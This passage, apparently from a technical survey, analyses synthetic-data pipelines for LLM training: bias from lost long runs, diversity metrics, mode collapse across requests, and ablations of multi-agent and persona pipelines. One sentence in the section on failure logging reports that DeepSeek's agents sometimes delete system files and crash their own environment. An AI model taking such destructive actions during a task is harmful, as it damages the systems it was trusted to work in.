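With one failure per ten hours of running time (*λ* = 0.1), a five-minute customer conversation finishes 99.2% of the time and a two-hour programming task 81.9%. If a dataset starts as 90% conversations and 10% programming tasks, the programming tasks make up 8.4% of the finished rows.

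With one failure every two hours, the conversation finishes 95.9% of the time but the programming task only 36.8%, so the programming task's share of the dataset falls from 10% to 4.1%. The pipeline still completes 90% of its rows, so a developer who checks only the overall completion rate would not notice that nearly two-thirds of the long programming runs are missing.

A time limit is harsher on long runs than a constant failure rate, because it eliminates every run that exceeds it. Upstage's agents had limits on both turns and elapsed time when they generated training examples of office work. This is offline data generation, so the concern about losing long runs applies directly, but the report doesn't include the number of runs that reached a limit.

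Raising throughput can also cause more samples to be lost to time limits, because a busier server usually produces more tokens in total but takes longer over each run. If heavier load makes every run take 50% longer, a 50-minute task will miss a one-hour limit. In their web-question pipeline, Wang and colleagues aimed for about 15 simultaneous requests per copy of the large model, partly to avoid timeouts. DeepSeek runs more than 2,500 containers on one machine and reports that packing them this densely can distort time-sensitive tests because the containers interfere with each other.

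A limit on tokens or turns avoids this dependence on load, though it still removes tasks that need long solutions. When DeepSeek rewards teams of agents for working quickly, it calculates most of their time from token counts at fixed speeds, so the reward depends less on how busy the servers were. A data pipeline could set its time limits the same way.

### The crash test in Matrix

Matrix has *at-most-once* execution, meaning that it never automatically repeats a step after a crash. A component called a broker tracks which agent holds which row. If an agent crashes, the broker marks its rows as failed and sends them to be saved, and the developer can rerun them later. Repeating the step automatically would recover more rows, but some actions might happen twice. If the assistant issued Maria a refund just before the crash, the repeated step could issue another.

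Wang and colleagues tested this by generating 200,000 teacher-student dialogues twice. In one run they killed a randomly chosen agent every 12 minutes, seven times in all. The agents restarted within seconds.

| | No crashes | Seven crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost dialogues | 0 | 4,080 |
| Running time (hours:minutes) | 1:26 | 1:19 |
| Tokens per second | 75,579 | 72,059 |
| Tokens generated | 391.2 million | 340.3 million |
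| Tokens per dialogue started | 1,956 | 1,702 |
| Agreement on the right answer | 0.4781 | 0.4856 |

The system recovered well, losing 2% of the dialogues and 5% of its throughput. The losses varied greatly by role. The system lost 1,474 dialogues when the agent that played the student was killed, an average of 1,090 when the agent killed played the teacher, 212 when it extracted answers, and only one when it compared them. A crash destroys whatever an agent is holding at that moment, so one would expect this pattern if dialogues spend most of their time with the two agents that write them.

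The surviving data also looks different. Correctness was 0.0075 higher in the run with crashes, nearly five times the difference that chance would typically produce if the dialogues were independent. That run had 13% fewer tokens per dialogue, or 11% fewer excluding the 4,080 lost dialogues. The paper does not explain either difference.

Losing long, difficult dialogues would push both numbers in the observed direction, but it probably can't explain all of the change. The run with crashes produced about 50.9 million fewer tokens. For the lost dialogues alone to explain that, they would have needed about 12,500 tokens each, more than six times the average. To explain the rise in correctness, they would have had to end in the right answer only about 12% of the time, compared with 48% overall. That rate is conceivable for dialogues in which the two sides kept disagreeing, but the token figure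 is much harder to believe.

Something else may therefore have differed between the runs, such as the mix of questions. Matrix's earlier run of a million dialogues, which had no deliberate crashes, came close to the crash-free run on both measures, so the run with crashes is the unusual one. One run under each condition isn't enough to establish the cause. Several runs on the same questions, with a record of how long each lost dialogue was at the time of the crash, would be much more informative.

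### Detecting and repairing the loss

A finished dataset can't reveal this bias by itself, because the missing rows are not in it. The pipeline has to keep a record of every row it starts, including:

- the seed, the task and the number of the attempt
- the start and end times, and the tokens and turns used so far
- the agent that held the row when it stopped, and the load on the servers
- the outcome, with a specific reason for any failure

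With these records, a developer can compare completion rates across tasks and see whether failures cluster at a time limit. Comparing the average length of failed and finished runs is less reliable. A run that crashed after 20 minutes might have needed two hours, so its recorded length is only the least time it could have needed. Standard statistical methods exist for such incomplete durations, and medical researchers use them when patients leave a study early.

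The reason a run failed matters because some failures belong in the data. *Frontis-MA1* distinguishes six outcomes for each program, including a timeout, a runtime error and a missing submission. DeepSeek's agents sometimes delete system files and crash their own environment, and the company counts this as a failed attempt. Upstage excludes runs that failed because the environment broke down through no fault of the model. A pipeline that recorded both cases as "crashed" could count a server fault as the agent's failure or discard evidence of destructive behavior.

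Re-running failed rows helps with some causes more than others.

| Cause | Rows most at risk | Effect of re-running |
|---|---|---|
| Random crash or network error | Long runs | Recovers most tasks, but favors shorter attempts |
| Time limit | Long runs, and any run on a busy server | Works if the new attempt is faster or the limit is higher |
| Token or turn limit | Tasks that need long solutions | Works if the limit is higher or the agent finds a shorter solution |
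| Stopping at a target count | Runs still in progress | Unnecessary if the pipeline lets them finish |
| Agent damages its environment | Tasks that invite risky actions | Can hide a real failure |

For random crashes, a few attempts are often enough to complete a task. A two-hour task with a 36.8% chance of finishing has a 90% chance of finishing at least once in five attempts. But recovering the task doesn't necessarily recover the kind of trajectory that was lost. Suppose half the attempts at a task take five minutes and half take two hours, with an average of one failure every two hours as before. If the pipeline re-runs the task after each crash and saves the first success, 72% of the saved trajectories will be short, regardless of the limit on attempts. The student would then be trained on too few examples of an agent working through a problem at length.

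Resuming an interrupted run from where it stopped avoids this. DeepSeek makes this possible by saving the model's state after every token. A pipeline of agents would also have to save the state of the tools, or the assistant might resume with an order system that has no record of the last refund.

Copying surviving examples is a weaker repair. When more than half the attempts in a group are valid, Upstage duplicates some of the valid ones to restore the group's original size. This suits a training method that compares attempts at the same task, but in a finished dataset it would add repetition without recovering what was lost. Giving extra weight to long runs that survived also can't restore a task that never finished.

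*Frontis-MA1* used a more promising method for its offline data, sampling each task until it had enough accepted examples or had used up that task's budget. Sampling stopped early on easy tasks, which left more attempts for difficult ones, and the collection produced 26,259 examples. Tasks that used up their budget without an accepted example would still be missing, but a log would show which ones they were.

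## Generation experiments: how output repeats across independent requests

A pipeline can finish every row it starts and still produce a repetitive dataset. Large pipelines run thousands of requests at once, and each starts with an empty context, so the model has no record of what it wrote in the others. One prompt about the kettle shop can produce thousands of scenarios about late returns because that scenario is the most probable one every time.

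Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, call this repetition across independent requests "cross-batch mode collapse". It differs from model collapse, which occurs when developers repeatedly train models on earlier models' output. Here the model stays the same and draws its 200th answer from the same probabilities as its first. Because the earlier answers already contain most of the likely ideas, the 200th will probably repeat one of them.

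### Why ten times the requests give fewer than ten times the ideas

If idea *i* has probability *pᵢ* of appearing in one request, *N* independent requests all miss it with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*. Adding up the chances that each idea appears at least once gives the expected number of distinct ideas:

E[distinct ideas] = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*]

In an invented example, the task writer can produce 1,110 scenarios. Ten common ones have a probability of 8% each, 100 less common ones 0.19% each, and 1,000 rare ones 0.001% each. The table compares this skewed writer with one that produces every scenario with equal probability.

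| Requests | Distinct scenarios, skewed | Distinct scenarios, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 659 |
| 10,000 | 205 | 1,110 |
| 100,000 | 742 | 1,110 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 requests doesn't quite double the number of distinct scenarios. After 1,000 requests, the next one has about a 4% chance of producing a new scenario, and after 10,000 the chance is below 1%.

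Matrix generated dialogue 6.8 times as fast as the older program. In the example above, that speed-up would raise the number of requests from 1,000 to 6,800, but the number of distinct scenarios only from 105 to 176. Real pipelines usually vary their prompts, so less of their output is repeated, but examples per hour can still greatly overstate the amount of new material in a dataset.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models and finds them repetitive for common forms and topics. At that scale, however, the models also wrote novel poems, and for unusual prompts their variety approached that of human poets. Developers can therefore get more variety by sampling more, but many of the samples will be repeats.

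### Why a higher temperature helps only a little

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it often reduces repetition less than expected. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies 14 models to find out why. It mentions that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, and that 59% of the stories in one GPT-4 dataset begin "Once upon a time".

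At a typical step, a few tokens hold most of the probability, and a long tail mixes sensible and nonsensical tokens. A higher temperature moves probability into the tail, where much of it goes to nonsensical tokens because there are so many of them. Many sampling methods prevent this by cutting off the tail, but this also removes sensible alternatives. Agent pipelines can tolerate few such errors because one odd token in a tool call can spoil the whole row.

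The loss of variety compounds over a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure diversity as the effective number of valid outputs divided by the number of possible valid outputs. They prove an upper limit on this ratio for a simplified case in which each token is a constant factor less likely than the one ranked above it. If nearly every output has to be valid, the limit roughly halves at each point where the text could validly continue in more than one way. With ten such points, the model would effectively cover at most about a thousandth of the valid texts.

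The researchers also tested whether the model could produce the missing alternatives. A judge model marked which tokens could lead to a valid text, and for the first two tokens the researchers sampled only from those. Average diversity, measured with embeddings, rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary method, though the results varied widely. The model had assigned some probability to these alternatives, but ordinary sampling couldn't separate them from nonsense.

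### Measuring diversity

A diversity score is useful only if it reflects differences that matter, as Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*. The common measures each miss different ones.

N-gram diversity compares short sequences of words. One version divides the number of different three-word sequences in a dataset by the total number of three-word sequences. It takes little compute and detects stock phrases, but it misses paraphrases. Lingo and Chhajer give the example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which share no words but describe the same product.

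The other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and usually close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Embeddings can miss template collapse, in which examples share openings and structure but differ in topic.

Mean embedding distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of texts. A few large differences can hide many copies. A dataset of 100 conversations made up of 50 copies each of two unrelated scripts has a mean distance of about 0.5. A dataset of 100 different conversations, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, would have almost the same score.

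The Vendi score separates these two datasets. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it, the calculation starts with a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* texts. It divides the table by *n*, finds the eigenvalues *λᵢ* (numbers that summarize how much the texts vary in independent directions), and computes

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*)

For two conversations with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two unrelated conversations (*s* = 0) score 2, and two identical ones (*s* = 1) score 1. At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. The score therefore measures the effective number of different texts. It is 2 for the 50 copies of two scripts and about 20 for the 100 different conversations.

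The full table for a million examples would have a trillion entries, so developers have to use a sample or a shortcut. With ordinary cosine similarity, the score also can't exceed the number of values in each embedding, so if each embedding has 384 values, the score can't exceed 384, however many ideas the dataset contains.

The near-duplicate rate is the share of examples whose similarity to another example exceeds a threshold such as 0.85. It is easy to interpret, but a dataset in which every pair has a similarity of 0.84 would have a rate of zero. The rate also tends to rise with dataset size, because each example has more potential matches, so comparisons are fair only between datasets of similar size.

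Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures on datasets of 10,000 items in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's correlation with the correct ranking averaged 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Graph Entropy, which builds a network of the texts, did best with 0.88. Mean distance, the most popular measure, did worse than both, and the researchers advise against it.

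No measure reliably detected all three kinds of difference, and the results depended on the embedding model. For example, mean distance detected uneven topics poorly with one model and well with another. The tests used single sentences, so it's unclear how well the rankings would hold for agent trajectories with dozens of messages.

### Dynamic Context Evolution

Lingo and Chhajer measured repetition by sending GPT-5-mini 200 separate requests, each for a batch of five ideas. They did this for sustainable packaging, exam questions in biology and computer science, and creative writing prompts. They defined the collapse rate as the share of ideas in the last 50 batches that nearly duplicated an idea in the first 50, using a similarity threshold of 0.85.

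When every request used the same prompt, 34% of the ideas in the last 50 batches were repeats for exam questions, 8.4% for writing prompts and 4% for packaging. These are 85, 21 and 10 ideas out of 250. Each figure comes from one run. Three runs on packaging averaged 5.6%.

Their remedy, Dynamic Context Evolution, combines three components:

- The model rates how likely another model would be to produce each idea, and a filter discards ideas rated 0.10 or higher.
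- A memory stores the embeddings of all accepted ideas and rejects new ones that are too similar.
- Each new prompt lists recent and overused ideas, and applies one of four strategies in rotation, such as imposing an extreme constraint or borrowing from another industry.

The table shows the results of removing components in the packaging test. Clusters are groups of at least five similar ideas, and more clusters suggest a wider range of concepts.

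| Components | Runs | Average collapse rate | Clusters in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Obviousness rating | 2 | 3.2% | 14 |
| Changing prompts | 1 | 2.8% | 17 |
| Memory | 1 | 0.0% | 9 |
| Rating and memory | 3 | 0.0% | 2 |
| Changing prompts and memory | 1 | 0.0% | 19 |
| All three | 3 | 0.0% | 18 |

The zeros follow largely from the design. Memory rejects ideas above a similarity of 0.85, and the collapse rate uses the same threshold to count duplicates, so an accepted idea can't count as one. This guarantee disappears when the same ideas are measured with a different embedding model. The full method still scored zero on that test, but plain prompting scored only 0.8%, or about two ideas, so there was almost nothing to improve.

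The share of candidates that memory rejected is better evidence, because the design doesn't fix it in advance. For exam questions, memory rejected 15.5% of candidates when the prompt stayed the same and 8.1% when it changed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more repetitive model on the packaging task, the rejection rate fell from 30.1% to 11.0%. These are single runs, but the differences are large enough to suggest that changing the prompts steers a model away from what it has already written.

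The obviousness rating has much less support. Ideas rated as more obvious were barely closer to the center of the dataset (a correlation of −0.065 between rating and distance). Under plain prompting, the model rated 852 of 1,000 ideas at 0.10 or higher. When the prompt asked for ideas below 0.10, the published rejection counts imply that none failed the cutoff. The ideas may have become less obvious, or the model may just have given lower ratings.

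The study's other main score also uses these ratings. It multiplies each idea's rated unexpectedness by its distance from the nearest earlier idea. Lingo and Chhajer divide the last batch's average score by the first batch's, so each run's result depends on at most ten ideas. The result was 23.6% for the full method and 20.4% for plain prompting, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 26.1% for memory alone, which was run only once.

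The cluster counts are only slightly more reliable. Plain prompting gave 2, 14 and 17 clusters in its three runs, while the full method gave 18, 18 and 17. But when Lingo and Chhajer allowed clusters as small as three ideas, plain prompting averaged 33 clusters and the full method averaged 20.

Removing repeats can also leave too little data. The researchers trained small classifiers to sort exam questions into five categories. The score was 83.8% with 355 plainly prompted questions and 12.7% with the 54 from the full method. Relaxing the similarity threshold to 0.90 gave 164 questions and a score of 44.9%. The plainly prompted questions may have had an unfair advantage, because each classifier was tested on questions from its own dataset, where near-duplicates could appear in both the training and test portions.

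The experiment shows that repetition can appear within a thousand ideas and depends strongly on the domain. A run of a million ideas would put far more strain on the memory and on the model's ability to find something new, but the study didn't measure runs of that size.

### The same answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared many more models, though with fewer answers per request. They gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model, at temperature 1.0. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. A sampling method designed to increase variety reduced this share to about 61%.

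Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Most of the 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Using several generators may therefore add less variety than their number suggests.

For comparison, randomly paired answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. This comparison overstates the repetition, because any two answers to the same request, such as two descriptions of an iPhone case, will have something in common. Human answers to the same requests would be a fairer baseline.

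One common explanation for this similarity is that training models to be helpful assistants narrows their output. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that much of the similarity was present after the first stage of this training, in which a model learns from example requests and answers, and that later stages increased it only modestly. They then looked for the cause in base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had assistant training.

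Researchers trained a base model with 8 billion parameters on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. The model learned the format but strongly preferred particular comparisons that were not in those examples. When the researchers added one example comparing time to a sandwich, 48% of the model's time metaphors were still about rivers. The model needed five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to learn the new comparison.

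The prompt alone could produce the same effect. Base models wrote varied metaphors when they simply continued a sentence, but when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of the Llama base model's time metaphors were about rivers, and 85% of OLMo 3's were about thieves. Switching to a base model therefore won't necessarily make a dataset more diverse, especially if the prompt resembles a chatbot conversation. The experiments cover metaphors on five topics and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result extends to tasks such as writing code.

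### Rewriting real documents

If repeated prompts lead to repeated answers, developers can put different material in each prompt. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, asked a model to rewrite existing texts instead of inventing new ones. To test diversity, they had Gemini Pro 1.5 remove offensive content from 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously abusive discussion board, then compared the results with 100,000 conversations the same model had invented.

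In samples of 10,000 from each dataset, the overlap in two-word phrases was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the invented conversations. Rewriting therefore preserved nearly all the variety of wording, while the invented conversations overlapped about three times as much as either set of messages. The mean embedding distance was also larger for the rewritten messages (1.1) than for the invented conversations (0.99).

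The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of rewriting, because the original messages and the invented conversations differ in subject and style as well as in source. It also averages over pairs, which can hide clusters of copies. Still, a plot of the embeddings showed several dense clusters among the invented conversations and none among the rewritten messages, which supports the main conclusion.

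The source material limits this variety. Ten rewrites of one document will probably resemble each other, so a pipeline needs many different documents. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues estimate that rewriting could, in the worst case, take about a third of the computation needed to train a model on the same dataset. Smaller rewriting models would need less computation, and developers could use the rewritten data in several training runs.

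### Asking for several examples at once

A simpler method is to request a list. The model can see the earlier items while it writes the later ones, so it can avoid repeating them. In the example with 1,110 scenarios, a list of 20 different scenarios must include at least ten outside the common group. Twenty separate requests would produce only four such scenarios on average.

El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, tested this with software requirements, such as statements about security. They generated 500 examples per category, requesting either one or 20 at a time. Requesting 20 at a time reduced phrase repetition by 25% to 28% and average similarity by 22% to 28%. Classifiers trained on those examples also scored 6 to 43.8 percentage points higher on real requirements across all four tasks.

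The study used one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other models. Pursuing diversity for its own sake can also lower scores. When a second method automatically revised the prompts to make examples less similar, the score rose by 32.5 points on one task but fell by 4.5 and 7.8 points on two others.

Longer lists cover more of the possible answers, but each added item eventually contributes less. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 48% of the possible answers to simple questions with a list of ten, 92% with a list of 100 and 97% with a list of 1,000. Asking for probabilities along with the answers, a technique called verbalized sampling, made little difference and sometimes reduced coverage.

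Asking for 20 examples in one request takes one-twentieth as many calls as asking for them separately, and the server processes the instructions only once. However, the model has to write the examples one after another, while 20 separate requests can run in parallel. A formatting error or crash can also destroy all 20 examples, and a request that runs longer is more likely to fail. Lists therefore work best for short items such as scenarios, which other agents can then turn into full conversations in parallel. Separate lists can still repeat one another, because no request includes the output of the others.

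### Shared memory and speed

Sharing a memory between requests would reduce this repetition, but it makes the requests harder to run in parallel. In Dynamic Context Evolution, each prompt depends on the ideas accepted from the previous batch, so the batches run in sequence. If a batch of five ideas took 30 seconds, a million ideas would take 69 days.

Parallel workers can avoid waiting by using whatever is in the memory when they start, but its contents are already out of date. At Matrix's largest setting, with 12,400 rows in progress, a new prompt could not include ideas still being written in the other rows.

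In the example with 1,110 scenarios, 2,000 requests that all start without a memory would produce about 128 distinct scenarios. If the pipeline instead ran 1,000 requests, recorded the results and told the next 1,000 to avoid them, the total would rise to about 350. If it ran one request at a time with a complete memory, it would find all 1,110 before the 2,000th request. This calculation assumes that the model follows the list of exclusions perfectly, which becomes less realistic as the list grows.

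Developers have at least three ways to reduce repetition without running every request in sequence. No published experiment appears to have compared their speed and diversity on the same pipeline, so most of the table is inference.

| Method | Effect on speed (inferred) | Repetition that remains (inferred) | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded seeds | Workers never wait for each other | The same idea arising from different seeds | Rewritten messages kept the variety of their sources |
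| Periodic synchronization | Some waiting, or memory that is out of date | Repeats among requests between updates | Changing prompts reduced rejections, but only in sequential runs |
| Later deduplication | Full generation speed, with part of the output discarded | Paraphrases below the similarity threshold | Pooling three runs and removing near-duplicates gave a collapse rate of zero, as the filter guaranteed |

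Sharding divides the seeds among the workers before generation starts. For example, one worker might receive documents about damaged goods while another receives documents about late deliveries. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (2024) notes that most methods for increasing diversity act at the generation stage, through seeds, prompts or sampling settings. Sharding acts through the seeds, so it suits large pipelines, which already need a list of them.

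The seeds have to differ in substance. Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that answers could contain identical phrases even when the request was reworded. For conversations, a seed could also specify the sequence of events. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes planning this sequence before writing the dialogue, to produce rare cases such as a customer who remains confused for a long time.

Periodic synchronization updates the shared memory after a fixed number of rows. If all workers stop for each update, one slow row can delay the others, just as in batch-level scheduling. Letting workers read the latest available copy avoids the wait but allows more repeats. The lists of earlier ideas also make prompts longer and more varied, but placing the lists at the end would preserve most of the benefit of prefix caching.

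Deduplicating after generation is the easiest method to add to a fast pipeline, but it can't supply ideas the model never produced. In the skewed example, 10,000 requests produce only 205 distinct scenarios, so a perfect filter would discard 98% of the output and waste the computation used to generate it. Comparing every pair in a dataset of a million examples would take about 500 billion comparisons, so large projects need approximate search methods.

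The similarity threshold can also remove useful examples. A conversation about a kettle returned after 29 days and one about a kettle returned after 31 may have almost identical embeddings, but only the first should end in a refund. A student needs both to learn where the limit lies. A deduplication filter for agent data should therefore compare the correct outcome and the tool calls as well as the text.

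Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, to check during a run whether more requests are worthwhile. It divides the number of ideas that have appeared exactly once by the number of requests so far, which approximates the chance that the next request will produce a new idea. In the skewed example, about 38 scenarios would have appeared exactly once after 1,000 requests, so the next request would have about a 3.8% chance of producing a new one. At that point, new seeds would probably add more to the dataset than a faster server.

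## Pipeline ablations: what extra agents, models and personas change

Many pipelines use several cooperating LLM agents in the hope of producing more varied or more accurate data. A fair test would compare such a pipeline with a single well-prompted model given the same amount of computation. Several recent ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a pipeline) instead compare equal numbers of finished examples, even though the larger pipeline uses more computation per example.

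The word "multi-agent" also covers several different changes. If the kettle shop replaced its single prompt with a pipeline, it might add:

- roles, such as a simulated customer and a judge
- steps, such as a second draft of each conversation
- models, with Qwen writing some conversations and Llama others
- seeds, such as lists of products and complaints
- real tools, such as a working order database

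One model can play every role and carry out every step in a multi-agent pipeline, and a single prompt can use the same seeds. Better data from the pipeline may therefore have little to do with the number of agents.

### Document types and revision in Privasis

*Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1.4 million invented private documents, such as medical notes and financial records, for privacy research. For each document, an LLM first invents a person to go with a given first name. It then lists possible types of document about that person, and the pipeline picks one at random. The pipeline chooses the background situation and the format in the same way before the LLM writes a draft.

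Up to three rounds of revision follow. In each round, an LLM judge compares a new draft with the current one for detail and realism. The pipeline also takes a sample of finished documents and calculates how much each draft would add to the sample's Vendi score (the effective number of different texts). It accepts the new draft if a weighted sum of the two results is high enough.

The ablation used 500 documents from gpt-oss-120b.

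| Version | Vendi score | Average similarity | Two-word phrase diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 57.3 | 0.322 | 0.890 |
| No revision | 53.2 | 0.324 | 0.885 |
| Revision without the diversity term | 50.1 | 0.354 | 0.863 |
| No document type or format | 39.4 | 0.408 | 0.905 |

Removing the document type and format cut the Vendi score by 31%, even though the diversity term was still in use. But phrase diversity rose, so a developer who measured only phrase diversity would have chosen the most repetitive version.

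Revision alone made the documents more alike, but adding the diversity term more than reversed this. However, the term selects drafts partly for their Vendi score, so some increase in that score is expected. Average similarity was almost the same with full revision as with none. The 4.1-point gain over the unrevised version is also uncertain, because the full pipeline with the same generator scored 57.3 here and 62.8 in a separate comparison of models, a difference of 5.5 points.

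The versions used different amounts of computation. Revision can add three more drafts of about 527 words each, plus the judge's comparisons, while the list of ten candidate formats is only about 420 words long. The varied seeds, which contributed the most diversity, therefore probably took less computation than revision.

### Coverage, local variety and critics

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) spend much of their effort on the seeds in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*. Their system, Simula, uses an LLM to divide a subject into factors and expand each factor into a taxonomy, a tree of increasingly specific categories. For the kettle shop, "complaint" might branch into "late return" and then "late because the customer was in hospital". The system draws a combination of categories and writes an instruction for it. It can make the instruction more complex before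 generating the example, which critics then check.

This design separates coverage of combinations from variety within each combination. Twenty products, 10 complaints and 5 kinds of customer give 1,000 combinations. A dataset of 500 conversations can cover at most half of them. A dataset of 4,000 can include each combination four times, but those four conversations then need to differ from one another.

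Davidson and colleagues compared five versions of their pipeline. The simplest used only the broadest categories in the taxonomies and wrote each example directly. Drawing from deeper levels increased embedding diversity across the whole dataset. Writing varied instructions, and making half of them more complex, increased the differences between neighboring examples. The two effects were generally additive.

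They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma student on datasets of up to 512,000 examples, with ten training runs for each setting. Deeper categories alone did not beat the simplest version on law exam questions, and varied instructions alone stopped helping early on a test of cybersecurity knowledge. Using both improved results on every dataset and at every size.

The critics had little effect on diversity. They check separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, because a model tends to agree with whatever a question suggests. They rejected 2% to 9% of the examples in four domains and 61% of the law questions, where the teacher model scored only 57%. Davidson and colleagues report that the critics significantly improved student models' performance on a multilingual exam benchmark, where they had removed just 3% of the data, and did not reduce it on the other datasets.

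The versions used very different amounts of computation, with the simplest needing as little as a fifth of the model calls per example. With the same number of calls, a developer could therefore make up to five times as many simple examples. The extra examples wouldn't help much where the student has stopped improving, but on GSM8K students were still improving with more data from every version. Davidson and colleagues argue that a smaller, better dataset still saves money overall, because training costs much more than generation.

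Extra steps are easier to justify when they improve the taxonomies, because a developer pays for them once and can spread the cost over half a million examples. Repeated proposals followed by a critic recovered 74% to 78% of the categories in expert taxonomies, while a single request recovered 50% to 52%.

### Personas and a simulated society

Personas are another kind of seed, and some pipelines let them interact. In *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024) created 1,000 agents from anonymized profiles on the social network X. Their simulator is called MATRIX and is unrelated to Meta's Matrix. An LLM gives each agent a life goal and a plan. The simulator sorts similar agents into 200 groups, and a coordinator in each group controls which agents learn about each action. A second component, MATRIX-Gen, turns the resulting scenes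 into requests for a chatbot. For example, it turned a scene in which an IT manager analyzes car data for a course into a request about how to adjust a prediction model.

A Llama-3-8B base model trained on 20,000 of these requests with answers outscored Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained on more than 10 million examples. On Arena-Hard, a test in which an LLM judges the answers, the scores were 22.7 and 20.6. On AlpacaEval 2, which an LLM also judges, the new model won 31.3% of its comparisons and Meta's model won 22.6%. After a correction for answer length, the figures were 24.2% and 22.9%, a gap about as large as the reported standard deviations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also ran the simulation and wrote the training answers, so the new model benefited indirectly from Meta's 10 million examples.

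Much of the student's score came from the second half of the data, which trained it to prefer answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct over its own. After only the first 10,000 examples, it scored 14.7 on both tests. Training from the same starting point on five existing preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and a version of Magpie, gave Arena-Hard scores of only 11.3 to 15.9. Those datasets could not include this student's own mistakes, so the advantage may come more from the choice of rejected answers than from the simulated society.

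Tang and colleagues also compared datasets of 10,000 ordinary examples each, again with a Llama-3-8B student. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Dataset | Source of the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MATRIX-Gen | Simulated society | 32.3 |
| Magpie | Requests and answers from a chat model | 29.7 |
| Tulu 3 | Mixed human and synthetic | 27.5 |
| WildChat | Real users' conversations | 27.2 |
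| Tulu 2 | Mixed human and synthetic | 24.4 |
| Evol-Instruct | LLM rewrites of earlier instructions | 23.2 |
| OpenHermes | Mixed human and synthetic | 22.3 |
| ShareGPT | Real users' conversations | 18.6 |

These datasets differ in topics and in who wrote the answers, and the comparison doesn't account for the computation used in the simulation. A more direct test changed only how the agents communicated. The average distance between examples was 0.609 with no communication, 0.621 with random communication and 0.666 when similar agents communicated. Ratings of realism rose from 3.04 to 3.09 and 3.27 out of 5, but the rater was the same model that had generated the data. Letting agents talk at random therefore added little, and grouping them by similarity added more. The conversations also required more model calls, which Tang and colleagues list as a limitation.

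Personas may provide much of the benefit without any interaction. In the PersonaHub dataset, an LLM writes requests from the points of view of many different people who never meet. A student model trained on PersonaHub's mathematics problems averaged 40.8 on six reasoning benchmarks, and one trained on MATRIX-Gen data averaged 50.7. But the MATRIX-Gen data also included programming tasks, and two programming benchmarks account for 83% of the gap. The mathematics scores were close. The PersonaHub student scored 87.3 on GSM8K and 69.6 on MATH-500, the MATRIX-Gen student scored 88.7 and 71.4, and both scored 13.3 on AIME.

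Another experiment suggests a simpler explanation for the society's success, which is that its instructions reflect specific real-life situations. Tang and colleagues sorted instructions by whether they could plausibly arise from such a situation. Student models trained on 10,000 instructions that could scored 14.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.2 for those trained on 10,000 that could not. A single model with a suitable prompt might be able to write such instructions, but the experiment did not test that.

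### Answers from one model or four

A pipeline can also use several different models. The gain could be small, because different models often gave similar answers in the experiments by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested how training on such a mixture affects a student model. They took the questions from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with human answers. A single Llama model answered every question for one dataset, while four models of similar size divided the questions for the other. In the group of smallest models, these four were Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon. Computation was roughly equal because both datasets used the same questions and similarly sized generators.

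They measured the perplexity of the students' output under the original 8-billion-parameter Llama. Perplexity is 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty and higher when the text is less predictable.

| Training data for the Llama student | Perplexity of its answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.30 |
| Answers from one small Llama | 1.26 |
| Answers from four small models | 1.38 |
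| Human answers | 2.68 |

Training on one source made the student's answers slightly more predictable, while training on four made them less predictable. Training on human answers had a much larger effect than either. Students trained on four sources were also better at predicting human text.

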